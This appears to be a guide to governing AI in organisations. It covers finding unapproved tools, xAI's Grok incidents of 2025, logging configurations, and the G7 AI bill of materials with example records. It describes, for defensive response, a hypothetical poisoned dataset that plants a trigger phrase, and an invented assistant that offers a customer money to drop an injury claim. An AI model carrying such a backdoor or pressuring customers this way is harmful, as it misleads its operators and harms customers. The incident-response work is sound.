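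**Expense and cloud bills.** Expense claims show who bought a tool, and that person can usually explain what it is for. Cloud bills may show that a team has rented specialised processors or is paying for a model by the word. Bills arrive weeks after the spending, and a card statement may list a reseller or an app store instead of the tool. An AI feature that a supplier adds at no extra charge won't appear on a bill.

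**API keys in code.** An API key is a password that a program sends when it calls an outside service. Scanners look for known patterns, such as the letters at the start of one type of Amazon key, and for strings too random to be words. Larsen and colleagues recommend running TruffleHog, a free scanner, over data exposed through Drift. According to Cloudflare, the thief also used TruffleHog. A scan for AI providers' keys finds programs that call a model with no person involved, which a staff survey could easily miss. It doesn't find keys that developers have stored properly in a vault, so it can miss the most careful teams. Checking the vault's own list of keys fills that gap.

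An employer can survey staff with an amnesty, asking everyone which AI tools they use and promising not to punish anyone for what they report before a set date. This is the only method that finds tools on personal phones and explains why people chose the tools they use, but staff may not answer honestly if they don't trust the employer. The employer should also state the limits of the promise at the start. If a nurse reports pasting patient records into a public chatbot, the hospital may have a legal duty to tell the patients or a regulator, even if it takes no action against the nurse.

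An organisation without time for all six should begin with access grants and keys in code. These checks find tools that can act on company data without anyone watching, and revoking a grant or a key is itself a shutoff control. Each tool found then has to be recorded in the inventory. If a security analyst revokes the note-taking tool's access without recording it, and a manager later reconnects the tool, the next analyst will have to find it again.

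### Estimating what remains unseen

An organisation can compare the results of two searches to estimate how many tools both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose network logs find 60 AI tools, expense records find 40, and 24 tools appear in both. The organisation then knows of 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 tools. Of the 40 tools in the expense records, the logs had also caught 24, which is 60%. If the logs catch 60% of all the tools in use, and they caught 60, then there must be about 100:

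60 × 40 / 24 = 100

About 24 tools therefore remain unseen (it is a coincidence that this equals the number in both lists).

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, so that a tool in the expense records is no more or less likely than any other to appear in the logs. This is seldom true of real searches. A chatbot that half the company uses will generate both traffic and subscriptions, while a tool that one person tried twice may generate neither. As a result, the two lists overlap more than they would by chance, and because we divide by the overlap, this lowers the estimate.

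The error can be large. In the following invented company, 160 tools are in use, and 40 of them are popular.

| Kind of tool | In use | In the logs | In expense records | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 40 | 30 | 28 | 21 |
| Rarely used | 120 | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| All | 160 | 60 | 40 | 24 |

The bottom row has the same three counts as before, so the formula still gives 100, but the true number of unseen tools is 84, not 24. Because the searches are independent within each kind of tool, the formula works if we apply it to each row separately, giving 30 × 28 / 21 = 40 and 30 × 12 / 3 = 120. An organisation can do the same by grouping the tools it has found by number of users and applying the formula to each group. The second estimate is less reliable because it rests on only three shared tools, and it would change a great deal if the searches had shared two or five.

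Careless matching instead makes the estimate too high. The logs may list a tool by its web address, while the card statement lists it under its parent company's name. If staff fail to match four of the 24 shared tools, the estimate rises from 100 to 60 × 40 / 20 = 120. No estimate from these two lists can cover free tools used on private phones, because neither search could find them.

In most organisations, then, the estimate of 100 is best read as a minimum. It is still useful to an executive who believes the 76 known tools are the only ones. It does not measure danger, since the formula counts a grammar checker and an agent with "Allow All" access as one tool each.

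### IBM's figures on shadow AI

IBM (2026) published its latest yearly study of data breaches on 29 July. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports from the study that the share of security incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year.

It is not entirely clear whether the 20% and 43% figures are shares of organisations or of incidents. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy Without Control* (2026) describes a rise from 20% to 43% "of the sample", which suggests organisations. ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more* described the earlier figure as the 20% of 600 organisations that had suffered a breach because of shadow AI. If both figures are shares of organisations, the number of firms with such a breach rose from about 120 to about 259. If the 43% is a share of incidents, we can't tell how many firms it represents.

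The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, ran the study, which IBM sponsored and analysed. The study covers 602 organisations in 17 industries that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) adds that the researchers conducted 3,558 interviews, and that IBM sells the kinds of security product that the findings favour.

The sponsor's interest is a reason for care, but the choice of sample limits the findings more. The study covers only organisations that had been breached, so we can't tell from it whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely. That would require knowing how common shadow AI is among similar firms that were not breached. ComplexDiscovery gives an average cost of $5.39 million for incidents involving shadow AI, against $4.99 million for all breaches in the study. Large firms may have both more unapproved tools and more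 expensive breaches, which could produce that gap even if shadow AI added nothing to the cost.

The increase may have occurred because more employees are using unapproved tools, or because investigators have become better at recognising them. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition to measure shadow AI, so there are only two years to compare. Neither year's figure would include firms that never traced their breach to an AI tool.

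The study's answers about governance are easier to interpret, because a firm generally knows whether it has a policy. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) reports that 38% of the breached organisations required IT approval before anyone deployed AI, down from 45% a year earlier, and that 68% lacked governance to manage AI or detect shadow AI, up from 63%. About half of that 68% were still drafting a policy, according to Emerging Europe. Unless the unbreached firms are very different, fewer unlisted tools now go through an approval step where someone could add them to the inventory.

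### The US government's lists

American federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020. Three years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed 23 agencies and found that 20 had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 had given complete information on each use. The other 15 had submitted lists with gaps or errors, such as not stating whether a use was planned or already in operation.

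The lists have since grown quickly. The White House budget office's combined list for 2024 had more than 1,700 uses, over twice as many as the year before. In July 2025 the GAO reported that generative AI uses at eleven agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Much of that growth must be real, but some may come from clearer instructions and more practice at reporting, as with IBM's figures. An April 2025 budget office memorandum kept the requirement to compile and publish the lists each year. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from listing individual uses, so the public lists leave out some of the government's most consequential systems.

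### Bans and approved tools

Banning every unapproved chatbot is quick and clear, and it makes sense where a single leak would be very serious, as with a law firm's sealed cases. But a ban also gives staff a reason to hide what they use. An employee who finds a chatbot blocked on a work laptop can photograph the screen and use the chatbot on a phone. Five of the six searches would not detect this, and the survey would find little if staff expected punishment.

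The alternative is to offer an approved tool that does the same job. The supplier then knows who its customer is and whom to call after a theft. Context.ai did not know this about Vercel. The organisation can also set limits on the tool and include it in an AI BOM. But approval is weak evidence of safety. Curry told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others. The approved tool must also be good enough that people want to use it, and the organisation must approve new ones quickly enough that people bother to ask.

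Organisations can avoid some of this choice by controlling what data AI tools can access instead of which tools staff use. They can let staff try a new tool with public information, but require an administrator's approval before any outside application can read company mail or files. If Vercel had set up its accounts this way, the employee could still have signed up for the office suite, but clicking "Allow All" would have sent a request to an administrator. The security team would also have learned about the tool from that request. But administrators must answer such requests promptly, and a team that receives dozens a week may start approving them without reading them.

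### Monitoring and privacy

Searching for AI tools also means monitoring employees. DNS logs record visits to the websites of clinics, trade unions and recruiters as well as chatbots. Some companies also decrypt web traffic to read prompts, which lets them check whether customer data has leaked but exposes anything private that staff have told a chatbot. European Union data protection law requires monitoring to be necessary and proportionate to a stated purpose. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say before an employer introduces monitoring.

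The searches that find the most dangerous tools are also the least intrusive, which reduces the conflict with employee privacy. Access grants, cloud bills and keys in code are records of company accounts and programs, so an administrator can examine them without seeing employees' personal browsing. These records would have led to the Context.ai tool at Vercel and the leftover Drift connections at Zscaler without anyone reading employees' prompts.

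Network logs are harder to justify but reveal tools the other methods miss, so the employer has to decide how much log data it needs. The furniture retailer could have a program compare its DNS log with a list of AI services each night, keep only the matches and delete the rest. It could count the matches by department rather than by person, and look up an individual only when an incident justifies it. The marketing department's manager would learn that about a dozen people use an unlisted image generator, and could ask them what they use it for. The drawback is that responders may have no record of who used the tool before the incident.

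## Recording prompts, fine-tunes and settings: Grok in 2025

An organisation can have an inventory of every AI tool it uses and still not know what changed when one of them went wrong. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had this problem twice in 2025. Its chatbot, Grok, has its own app and also answers on X, the social network xAI owns. Users there can tag the @grok account in a post and get a public reply. In May and July, the account posted offensive material for hours. Both times xAI blamed instructions that had reached the model and, by its account, the model itself had not changed.

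### An unauthorised edit in May

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a question about a baseball player's salary. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made "an unauthorized modification" to the X bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

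xAI gave no end time, did not name the person and did not publish the text. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) puts the episode at a few hours. Platformer adds that somebody deleted many of the replies, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made the edit got round it. Much the same had happened in February, when, by a co-founder's account, an employee pushed an unapproved change and Grok briefly censored sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recalls. After the May episode xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks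 to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

### Old instructions in July

At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated an "upstream code path" for @grok, meaning software that runs before a request reaches the model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update unexpectedly added a set of deprecated instructions. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

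xAI staff noticed bad answers on the morning of 8 July. They disabled @grok at about 3:13 PM, according to the copy of xAI's posts in *Groks instructies*, 16 hours after the update and at least three hours after they had seen the problem. They then looked for the responsible text by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and testing whether the behaviour stops. They settled on three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, Grok followed the thread. xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the system, added end-to-end tests and said it would publish the new prompt.

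Before that explanation appeared, people had suggested other causes. xAI's first statement, on 8 July, mentioned updating "the model", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Outsiders could examine the public prompts and found a plausible cause there. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) pointed to a line, added over the 4 July weekend, that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The software developer Simon Willison made a similar guess. xAI deleted that line on 9 July and put back a reworded version on 12 July, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), which compared the published versions.

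xAI eventually blamed different lines. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that at least one of them, the line about offending people, had never appeared in the published prompts. People who compared the public versions had therefore found a real change, made at about the right time, but not the one xAI identified. That change may still have contributed, since nobody outside the company can repeat xAI's tests to rule it out.

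An inventory entry with the model's name, owner and purpose would not have changed between 10 PM and midnight on 7 July. xAI said that no other service running on its Grok models was affected, which is consistent with a fault outside the model's weights. But Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who objects that a prompt tweak can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. If he is right, Grok's weights already made it vulnerable, and the old instructions exposed the weakness.

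### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI did publish its prompts, and for a while outsiders could follow changes within days. But staff copied them to GitHub by hand, and the July lines showed how much that could miss. Willison suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. By September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed the prompt collection as last updated on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated its other projects as recently as 10 September. Perhaps the prompts did not change in those ten months, but xAI had changed them three times in one week of July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still credits the company with releasing its prompts regularly, and dates the last update to December.

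Outsiders can't check whether the review of prompt edits became stricter. xAI's promise concerned employees who edit the prompt, but the July text arrived through a code update. The monitoring team's record is mixed at best. The July instructions went live at 11 PM, and xAI reported noticing their effects only the next morning, although there may have been few bad replies overnight. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, August 2026) described an unannounced halt to edit reviews at xAI's machine-written encyclopedia.

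### Recording the whole configuration

A configuration is the full set of parts that determine how an AI system behaves at a given moment. The furniture retailer's assistant has eight parts. Besides those already described, they include sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. They also include routing rules, which determine the model and prompt used for each message, for example when the retailer tries a new prompt on one customer in twenty.

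The retailer can give each configuration an identifier in four steps:

1. The program lists the eight parts in a fixed order, with a version name, a value or a hash for each.
2. It computes a hash of that list, which becomes the configuration's identifier.
3. When a new identifier appears, the program saves the list, and the texts and files behind it, in storage that staff can add to but not overwrite.
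4. It writes the identifier and the time next to every answer in the log.

A change to any part therefore produces a new identifier. The parts have to stay in a fixed order because rearranging them would also change the identifier. Times should be in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which has no daylight time. xAI dated the May edit to 3:15 AM "PST", but California was on daylight time, so the local time may have been 3:15 or 4:15.

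The table compares two invented configurations. Real hashes are much longer.

| Part | What the retailer records | 7c1e, from Monday 09:00 | b09a, from Monday 14:20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's model | Version name returned with the reply | 3 March version | 3 March version |
| Fine-tune | Hashes of the model file and of its training messages | 51d0, c6e4 | 51d0, c6e4 |
| System prompt | Hash of the text | e8a2 | 04f7 |
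| Sampling settings | Temperature, maximum length | 0.3, 400 words | 0.3, 400 words |
| Document index | Hash of the list of documents and their contents | 9b3c | 9b3c |
| Tools | Names and limits | Order lookup, refunds to $50 | Order lookup, refunds to $50 |
| Content filter | Supplier's version, threshold | 2.4, 0.80 | 2.4, 0.80 |
| Routing rules | Hash of the rules | d715 | d715 |

Suppose a customer complains on Wednesday that the assistant offered her $40 to drop an injury claim. The log shows that the answer came from configuration b09a. The responder compares b09a with 7c1e, sees that only the system prompt differs, and opens both saved prompts. The new one has an extra sentence about settling complaints without a transfer to staff. The responder then searches the log for b09a to find every other conversation that used that prompt, so the retailer knows which customers to check on.

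If the answer had come from prompt version 7c1e, the responder could have ruled out the new sentence as the cause. xAI left a similar question open in May 2025, after Grok also cast doubt on the Holocaust's death toll. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the 14 May prompt edit was responsible.

If several parts of a configuration differ, staff can rebuild the older configuration and swap in the new parts one at a time. Comparing configurations would have led xAI's staff directly to the old instructions, but they would still have needed ablation to find which lines caused the problem. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* reports that the effects of system prompts vary across tasks, contexts and models, so an old prompt with a new model is a new configuration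 and needs its own tests.

The saved texts are best kept under version control, which stores every version of a file with its author, time and reviewer. Programmers have long used it for code, and prompts are text files too. Someone can still bypass it, as happened in May. To prevent that, the retailer can have the live program reject any system prompt whose hash is not on an approved list. The retailer then needs a quick way to approve urgent fixes at night, or staff will look for a way around the check.

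### Prompts assembled while the program runs

Many companies don't store the final prompt anywhere. Legal, safety and marketing staff may each write a passage, and the program joins these to the date, the user's name and any text the user's settings add. Grok's published prompts are templates of this kind. The copy in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) uses switches to include or omit the lines about web search and memory. Willison found in April 2026 that OpenAI's coding agent Codex can insert further prompts at the end of a turn.

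If the retailer hashes the final text, which includes the customer's name, almost every conversation gets its own identifier, and searching by identifier becomes useless. Hashing only the stored passages misses anything that code adds later, such as the text xAI's code added in July.

The retailer can build the identifier from the stored passages and also hash the final text just before sending it to the model. A second program then reassembles the prompt from the recorded passages, the date and the customer's details, hashes it, and compares the two hashes. If they differ, unrecorded text has entered the prompt. A check like this could have caught the July instructions soon after 11 PM, unless someone had left them among the approved passages.

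The configuration also doesn't include what tools return, so the log needs the search results and documents that the model received for each answer. In mid-July 2025, xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. The answer could have changed even if xAI had kept the configuration the same, because the web had changed.

### Changes on the provider's side

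A model alias can defeat all of this, because a log of the requested name would not show a switch to a new version. The retailer should request a pinned version and store the version name from each reply, if the provider includes one.

Even when a customer pins a model version, the provider can make hidden changes. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, the connection that customers' programs use, and got the right answer without having supplied it. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced whatever contained the date. He concluded that OpenAI was probably adding its own system prompt, and said he would be more comfortable with this if he knew exactly what was in it.

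The Future of Life Institute found that seven of the nine developers it reviewed disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their deployed models. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, including updates, but not for its API, and it omits tool descriptions. While xAI kept its published collection of prompts current, the collection included the text it adds for API customers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. xAI has signed the relevant chapter, but customers can't rely on seeing those reports.

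Providers have legitimate reasons to keep their prompts secret. Neumann and colleagues list the protection of proprietary methods and the risk that users will learn how to get round safeguards. A provider could still meet most of a responder's needs by returning a hash of its hidden prompt with each reply. The customer could then see when the prompt had changed and ask about it.

Without that, the retailer can test for changes by sending the assistant the same 200 invented complaints every night. If the assistant offers money in 4 of them one week and 19 the next, and the identifier hasn't changed, the provider has probably changed something, because chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The test can't show what changed, and it will miss behaviour that none of the complaints provokes.

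Once a provider retires a version, the retailer can no longer rerun the old configuration to see whether it would have given the same harmful answer, so it should save its test results while the version is still available. Providers usually give notice, but it can be very short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access on 12 June to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July, according to a later model's system prompt that Willison quotes. A customer that had pinned either model would have needed a fallback for nearly three weeks.

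### Personal data in the logs

A log complete enough to explain a harmful answer also contains what customers typed, including addresses, injuries and complaints about named staff. European Union data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and lets people ask for deletion. Hashing a phone number doesn't anonymize it, because anyone can hash every possible number until one matches.

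The configuration lists contain little or no personal data, so the retailer can keep them for years and delete the conversations after, say, 90 days. The fine-tune's training files are an exception because they include customers' messages. If the retailer deletes a message on request, it should keep the file's old hash and note the deletion, or the mismatch in a later check will look like tampering.

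If a customer complains after four months, staff can look up which configuration was running at the minute she gives them, but the conversation will be past the 90-day limit, so they will have to rely on her screenshot for what the assistant wrote. When the retailer learns of an incident within the 90 days, it should copy the affected conversations to a restricted store before they expire or anyone deletes the embarrassing replies.

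## The G7 minimum elements for an AI bill of materials

The retailer can search its own saved configurations, but another company's software could not read them. A supplier that sells one assistant to a hundred shops needs a record that every customer can search, and a shop with twenty suppliers needs all their records in the same format. In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries agreed on what such a record should contain.

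### A voluntary list of 50 elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings these agencies together, wrote *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* (2026) with the European Commission. Italy and Germany led the work. The agencies published the guidance on 12 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. It builds on *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a concept paper that Germany's information security office (BSI) and its partners released in June 2025. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a page by the French agency ANSSI, lists faster response to vulnerabilities and security breaches among the benefits.

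The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies write that its elements "do not create requirements, standards, or legislation". A note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), suggests that the elements could still help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act.

AI systems are also software, so the agencies intend the elements to supplement an ordinary SBOM. On 29 July, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners in more than a dozen countries published a new list for software in general, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It replaces a US list from 2021, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*. An organisation starting now would use the July list for its software libraries and the G7's May list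 for its models and data.

The May list has 50 elements in seven groups, which the agencies call clusters. The last column gives invented entries for the furniture retailer's assistant.

| Cluster | Elements | What it describes | Part of the retailer's entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself | Version 14, Monday 14:20 UTC, signed by the retailer |
| System | 9 | The AI system as a whole | Sends customers' messages to the provider's API |
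| Models | 13 | Each model in the system | Sorting model, version 4, with its hash and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset used during a model's life | Customer messages from 2025, without names and addresses |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system | Web framework, database driver |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certificates and sources of vulnerability reports | Content filter 2.4 |
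| Performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures | Available 99.8% of the time last month |

### What a responder would look up

If a security firm warns that someone has planted a backdoor in a public language model, the retailer first has to find out whether it uses that model. Names are unreliable for this because developers reuse and abbreviate them (Friedman and Leiserson, *Driving AI Transparency*, 2026). The agencies therefore ask for at least one identifier that software can look up, such as a package URL, which gives a component's source, name and version in a single line. If a model has several identifiers, the record should list them all, because the warning may use any of them.

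A responder can then use the hash to check whether the retailer has the same file. The agencies ask for the hash of the weights or model file and, in a separate element, the name of the algorithm that produced it, because different algorithms give different values for the same file. Anyone without access to the file should enter "unknown", as the retailer must for its provider's model. Datasets also have a hash element, which works well for a fixed file of customer messages but less well for the document index, because the index's hash changes with every upload.

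Even if the hashes differ, the retailer may still be affected, because its sorting model could be derived from the bad one. A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models it comes from. The agencies put lineage in the "model description" element, together with capabilities and known limitations, so a producer could fill that element with a paragraph about languages and accuracy and never name the parent model. The "dependency relationship" element in the metadata is a better place for it. The agencies define two relationships there, one for a component that includes another and one for a component that derives largely from another, and software can assemble these into a graph.

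Data provenance matters when an incident stems from the data. The element covers the data's sources and creator, how the data was collected, cleaned and labelled, and, for synthetic data, how it was generated. An entry of "web crawl" would technically satisfy the element, but would not help a responder check whether the data includes pages from a site that attackers altered. Even a careful entry will omit harmful content that nobody has looked for.

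The guidance is weakest at linking datasets to models. Its dataset elements cover whether the data was used for pre-training, fine-tuning or evaluation, but there is no dedicated element for which model was trained on it. A producer can add that link as a dependency relationship, although the agencies describe that element in terms of software components. The link is usually obvious in a system with one model, but in a system with several, a responder who finds a bad dataset in the record may not be able to tell which model to switch off.

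The data flow element, in the system cluster, covers the points where information enters and leaves the system, the outside services the system calls, and the protocols agents use to communicate. Responders can use this information to decide which connections to cut and which companies to contact. A Drift customer that had recorded the chat agent's connection to Salesforce would have found both in one place.

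### Writing the record in CycloneDX and SPDX

The agencies did not choose a file format. Most SBOM producers already use CycloneDX or SPDX, and both now cover AI. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and is a standard of the industry body Ecma International. SPDX belongs to the Linux Foundation, and version 3.0 added profiles (sets of fields) for AI models and datasets.

In CycloneDX, the retailer's sorting model is one component in a list. This shortened entry gives its type, name, version and hash:

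```json
{
  "bom-ref": "message-sorter-4",
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "message-sorter",
  "version": "4",
  "hashes": [
    { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "51d0..." }
  ]
}
```

The first line is a label that other parts of the file can refer to. A separate section uses these labels to list what each component depends on:

```json
{
  "ref": "message-sorter-4",
  "dependsOn": ["public-base-2", "customer-messages-2025"]
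}
```

A program can follow these links, but this section does not identify one item as a parent model and the other as training data. CycloneDX has other fields for that, including a model card (a structured description of the model) that can point to its datasets.

SPDX 3 makes each link an object of its own and names the kind of link:

```json
{
  "type": "Relationship",
  "from": "message-sorter-4",
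  "relationshipType": "trainedOn",
  "to": ["customer-messages-2025"]
}
```

A second object, with the type "descendantOf", would connect the sorting model to the public model. The retailer could then search separately for models trained on a given dataset and models descended from a given model. SPDX files tend to be longer as a result. Either format is adequate if the producer fills in the links.

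### Producing, signing and updating it

Few people will type such files by hand. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that builds an SPDX 3.0 record from material developers already have. It takes settings and test results from MLflow, a program that logs training runs, and dataset details from the sites that host them. For fields that need prose, such as a model's limitations, it has a language model read the code and documentation. If one source has no value for a field, the tool tries the next. It then checks the file against the format and logs whatever is missing without stopping. That suits a first attempt at documentation, but before a release the retailer would do better to block any model whose record lacks a hash.

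The agencies include the digital signature of the record's author among the metadata. The author creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not show whether the entries are correct. Records made during training are more likely to be correct, because the computer can hash each dataset as it reads it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes a research tool called AIBoMGen that works this way.

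Under the guidance, authors change the record's version and timestamp whenever they edit it, and a separate timestamp shows when the AI system last changed. The agencies set no deadline for updating the record after the system changes. The retailer can have its release program write a new AI BOM each time a configuration gets a new identifier, and store the two together. Changes on the provider's side don't trigger a release, so a nightly job should also compare the version name in the provider's replies with the one on record.

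### Tracing a suspect dataset

The retailer has since added several smaller AI systems to its website assistant and merged their AI BOMs into one searchable list. The following invented graph contains three datasets, four models and six systems.

| Item | Kind | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Forum posts | Dataset | |
| Customer messages | Dataset | |
| Product photos | Dataset | |
| Public base model | Model | Forum posts |
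| Message sorter | Model | Public base model, customer messages |
| Photo matcher | Model | Product photos |
| Provider's model | Model | Unknown |
| Website assistant | System | Provider's model, message sorter |
| Complaints inbox | System | Message sorter |
| Review filter | System | Public base model |
| Catalogue writer | System | Provider's model |
| Photo search | System | Photo matcher |
| Damage checker | System | Photo matcher |

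A researcher announces that someone has planted text in the forum posts to make models treat messages containing a certain phrase as harmless. Each row lists what an item depends on, and the responder needs the reverse, so the search runs backwards:

1. Only the public base model lists the forum posts.
2. The message sorter and the review filter list the public base model.
3. The website assistant and the complaints inbox list the message sorter.
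4. Nothing lists the review filter, the assistant or the inbox, so the search ends.

The review filter, the website assistant and the complaints inbox depend on the suspect data. They may not behave badly, since later training can weaken a planted behaviour, but the responder knows which systems to test or switch off. Photo search and the damage checker do not depend on the suspect data, because the record lists all their dependencies and the forum posts are not among them. The responder cannot tell whether the catalogue writer does until the provider answers a question about its training data.

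If the message sorter's developer recorded the customer messages but forgot the public base model, the search stops after the second step, having found only the review filter.

| System | With every link | Without the sorter's parent |
|---|---|---|
| Review filter | Affected | Affected |
| Website assistant | Affected | Cannot tell |
| Complaints inbox | Affected | Appears clear |
| Catalogue writer | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
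| Photo search | Clear | Clear |
| Damage checker | Clear | Clear |

Staff still give the assistant some attention because it also uses the provider's model. They overlook the complaints inbox because its record looks complete, so it keeps filing injury reports as harmless while they work on the other systems.

An entry of "unknown" would have put the inbox on the list of systems to check. The retailer can therefore make its release program reject any model unless its entry names a parent, states that the developers trained it from scratch, or says "unknown". This keeps developers from leaving the answer out by accident, though they can still enter a wrong one.

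### What the elements leave out

No element is dedicated to prompts. The agencies mention them only under security controls, where they give defences against prompt injection (text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions) as an example. A company could have filled in all 50 elements for Grok in July 2025, and the record might have been the same before and after the old instructions returned, except for dates and version numbers. The retailer can put the hash of its system prompt in one of the custom fields that CycloneDX allows, but a customer's software would not be able to interpret that field.

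The group also considered an element for an AI system's level of autonomy. It accepted that autonomy matters to security, especially for agents, and that recording it could help responders judge how much damage a compromise might do. It left the element out because jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety rules. As a result, an assistant that only proposes refunds and one that issues them could have very similar records. Producers can still record autonomy in SPDX, which has a field for it.

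The agencies allow authors to enter "unknown" for several elements, including a model's version and hash. Entering "unknown" is better than guessing or leaving a blank, as the complaints inbox shows. But a company that rents all its models could follow the guidance and still produce a record with "unknown" in the fields a responder would check first.

The agencies say that an AI BOM is not sufficient alone and that organisations have to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Friedman and Leiserson point out that an AI BOM covers what an AI system consists of, not what it is doing at a given moment, and a scanner would not remove that limit. An agent may start up, borrow someone's permissions, call outside tools and disappear when its task ends. The minimum elements also do not include the person inside the organisation who is responsible for the system or the means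 of stopping it, so responders still need the inventory entry for both.

### How much public repositories document

Most companies that run their own models start from one that someone else published, usually on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models and datasets. Their AI BOMs can include little about that model beyond what its publisher documented.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used publishers' statements about parent models to arrange 1.86 million Hugging Face models into family trees. The result is a real and much larger version of the retailer's graph, but many branches are probably missing because publishers can leave the parent blank.

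Links from models to their training data are often missing too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) studied 152,246 of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025, choosing those that at least one user had "liked" and those models' ancestors. It could link only 39,942 of them, or 26%, to a dataset, even when it counted datasets that only an ancestor had declared. The models referred to 12,514 datasets, but 2,321 of these could not be matched to a dataset on the site, often because the publisher had left out part of the name. A search like the retailer's would have failed at those datasets.

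It also matters how a developer made one model from another. A quantised model, which stores its parent's weights less precisely to save memory, will probably keep most of the parent's faults, while a model made by merging several parents may have inherited some from each. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found that publishers had left empty more than half of the fields for recording this method, and more than half of the licence fields. The team trained classifiers to predict the missing values from each model's configuration file, which lists its technical settings. With the predictions included, they could follow 131,788 chains from model to model with the method known, up from 31,795. A responder can use a predicted value to decide where to look, but it belongs in an AI BOM only if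 the BOM's author marks it as a prediction.

Erfan and colleagues ran the largest test of actual AI BOMs. They used a free OWASP generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each and scored each BOM out of 100 for the share of fields filled in. The score gave extra weight to the model card and penalized missing important fields. The average was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7. Every BOM had a valid structure and a model name, but only 39.35% named a dataset, 16.74% listed technical limitations, and 9.76% had anything on safety risks. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

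The generator must have caused some of these gaps. Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty in every record, and it is hard to believe that none of so many publishers had written down what a model was for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear.

In an incident, the choice of fields matters more than the average score. None of the fields that Erfan and colleagues report holds the parent model or a hash of the weights, so a record could get the top score and still be useless for the search in the retailer's example.

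### How accurate the generators are

There is less evidence on whether filled fields are correct. Pepe and colleagues tested AIGen on eight open-source projects, and it produced 124 fields. They rated 59% of the fields perfect and another 32% good, with only minor omissions. The remaining 11 or so had substantial gaps or false statements. Values copied from training logs were consistently right. The errors were in the prose, where the language model sometimes invented details or lost track of long files.

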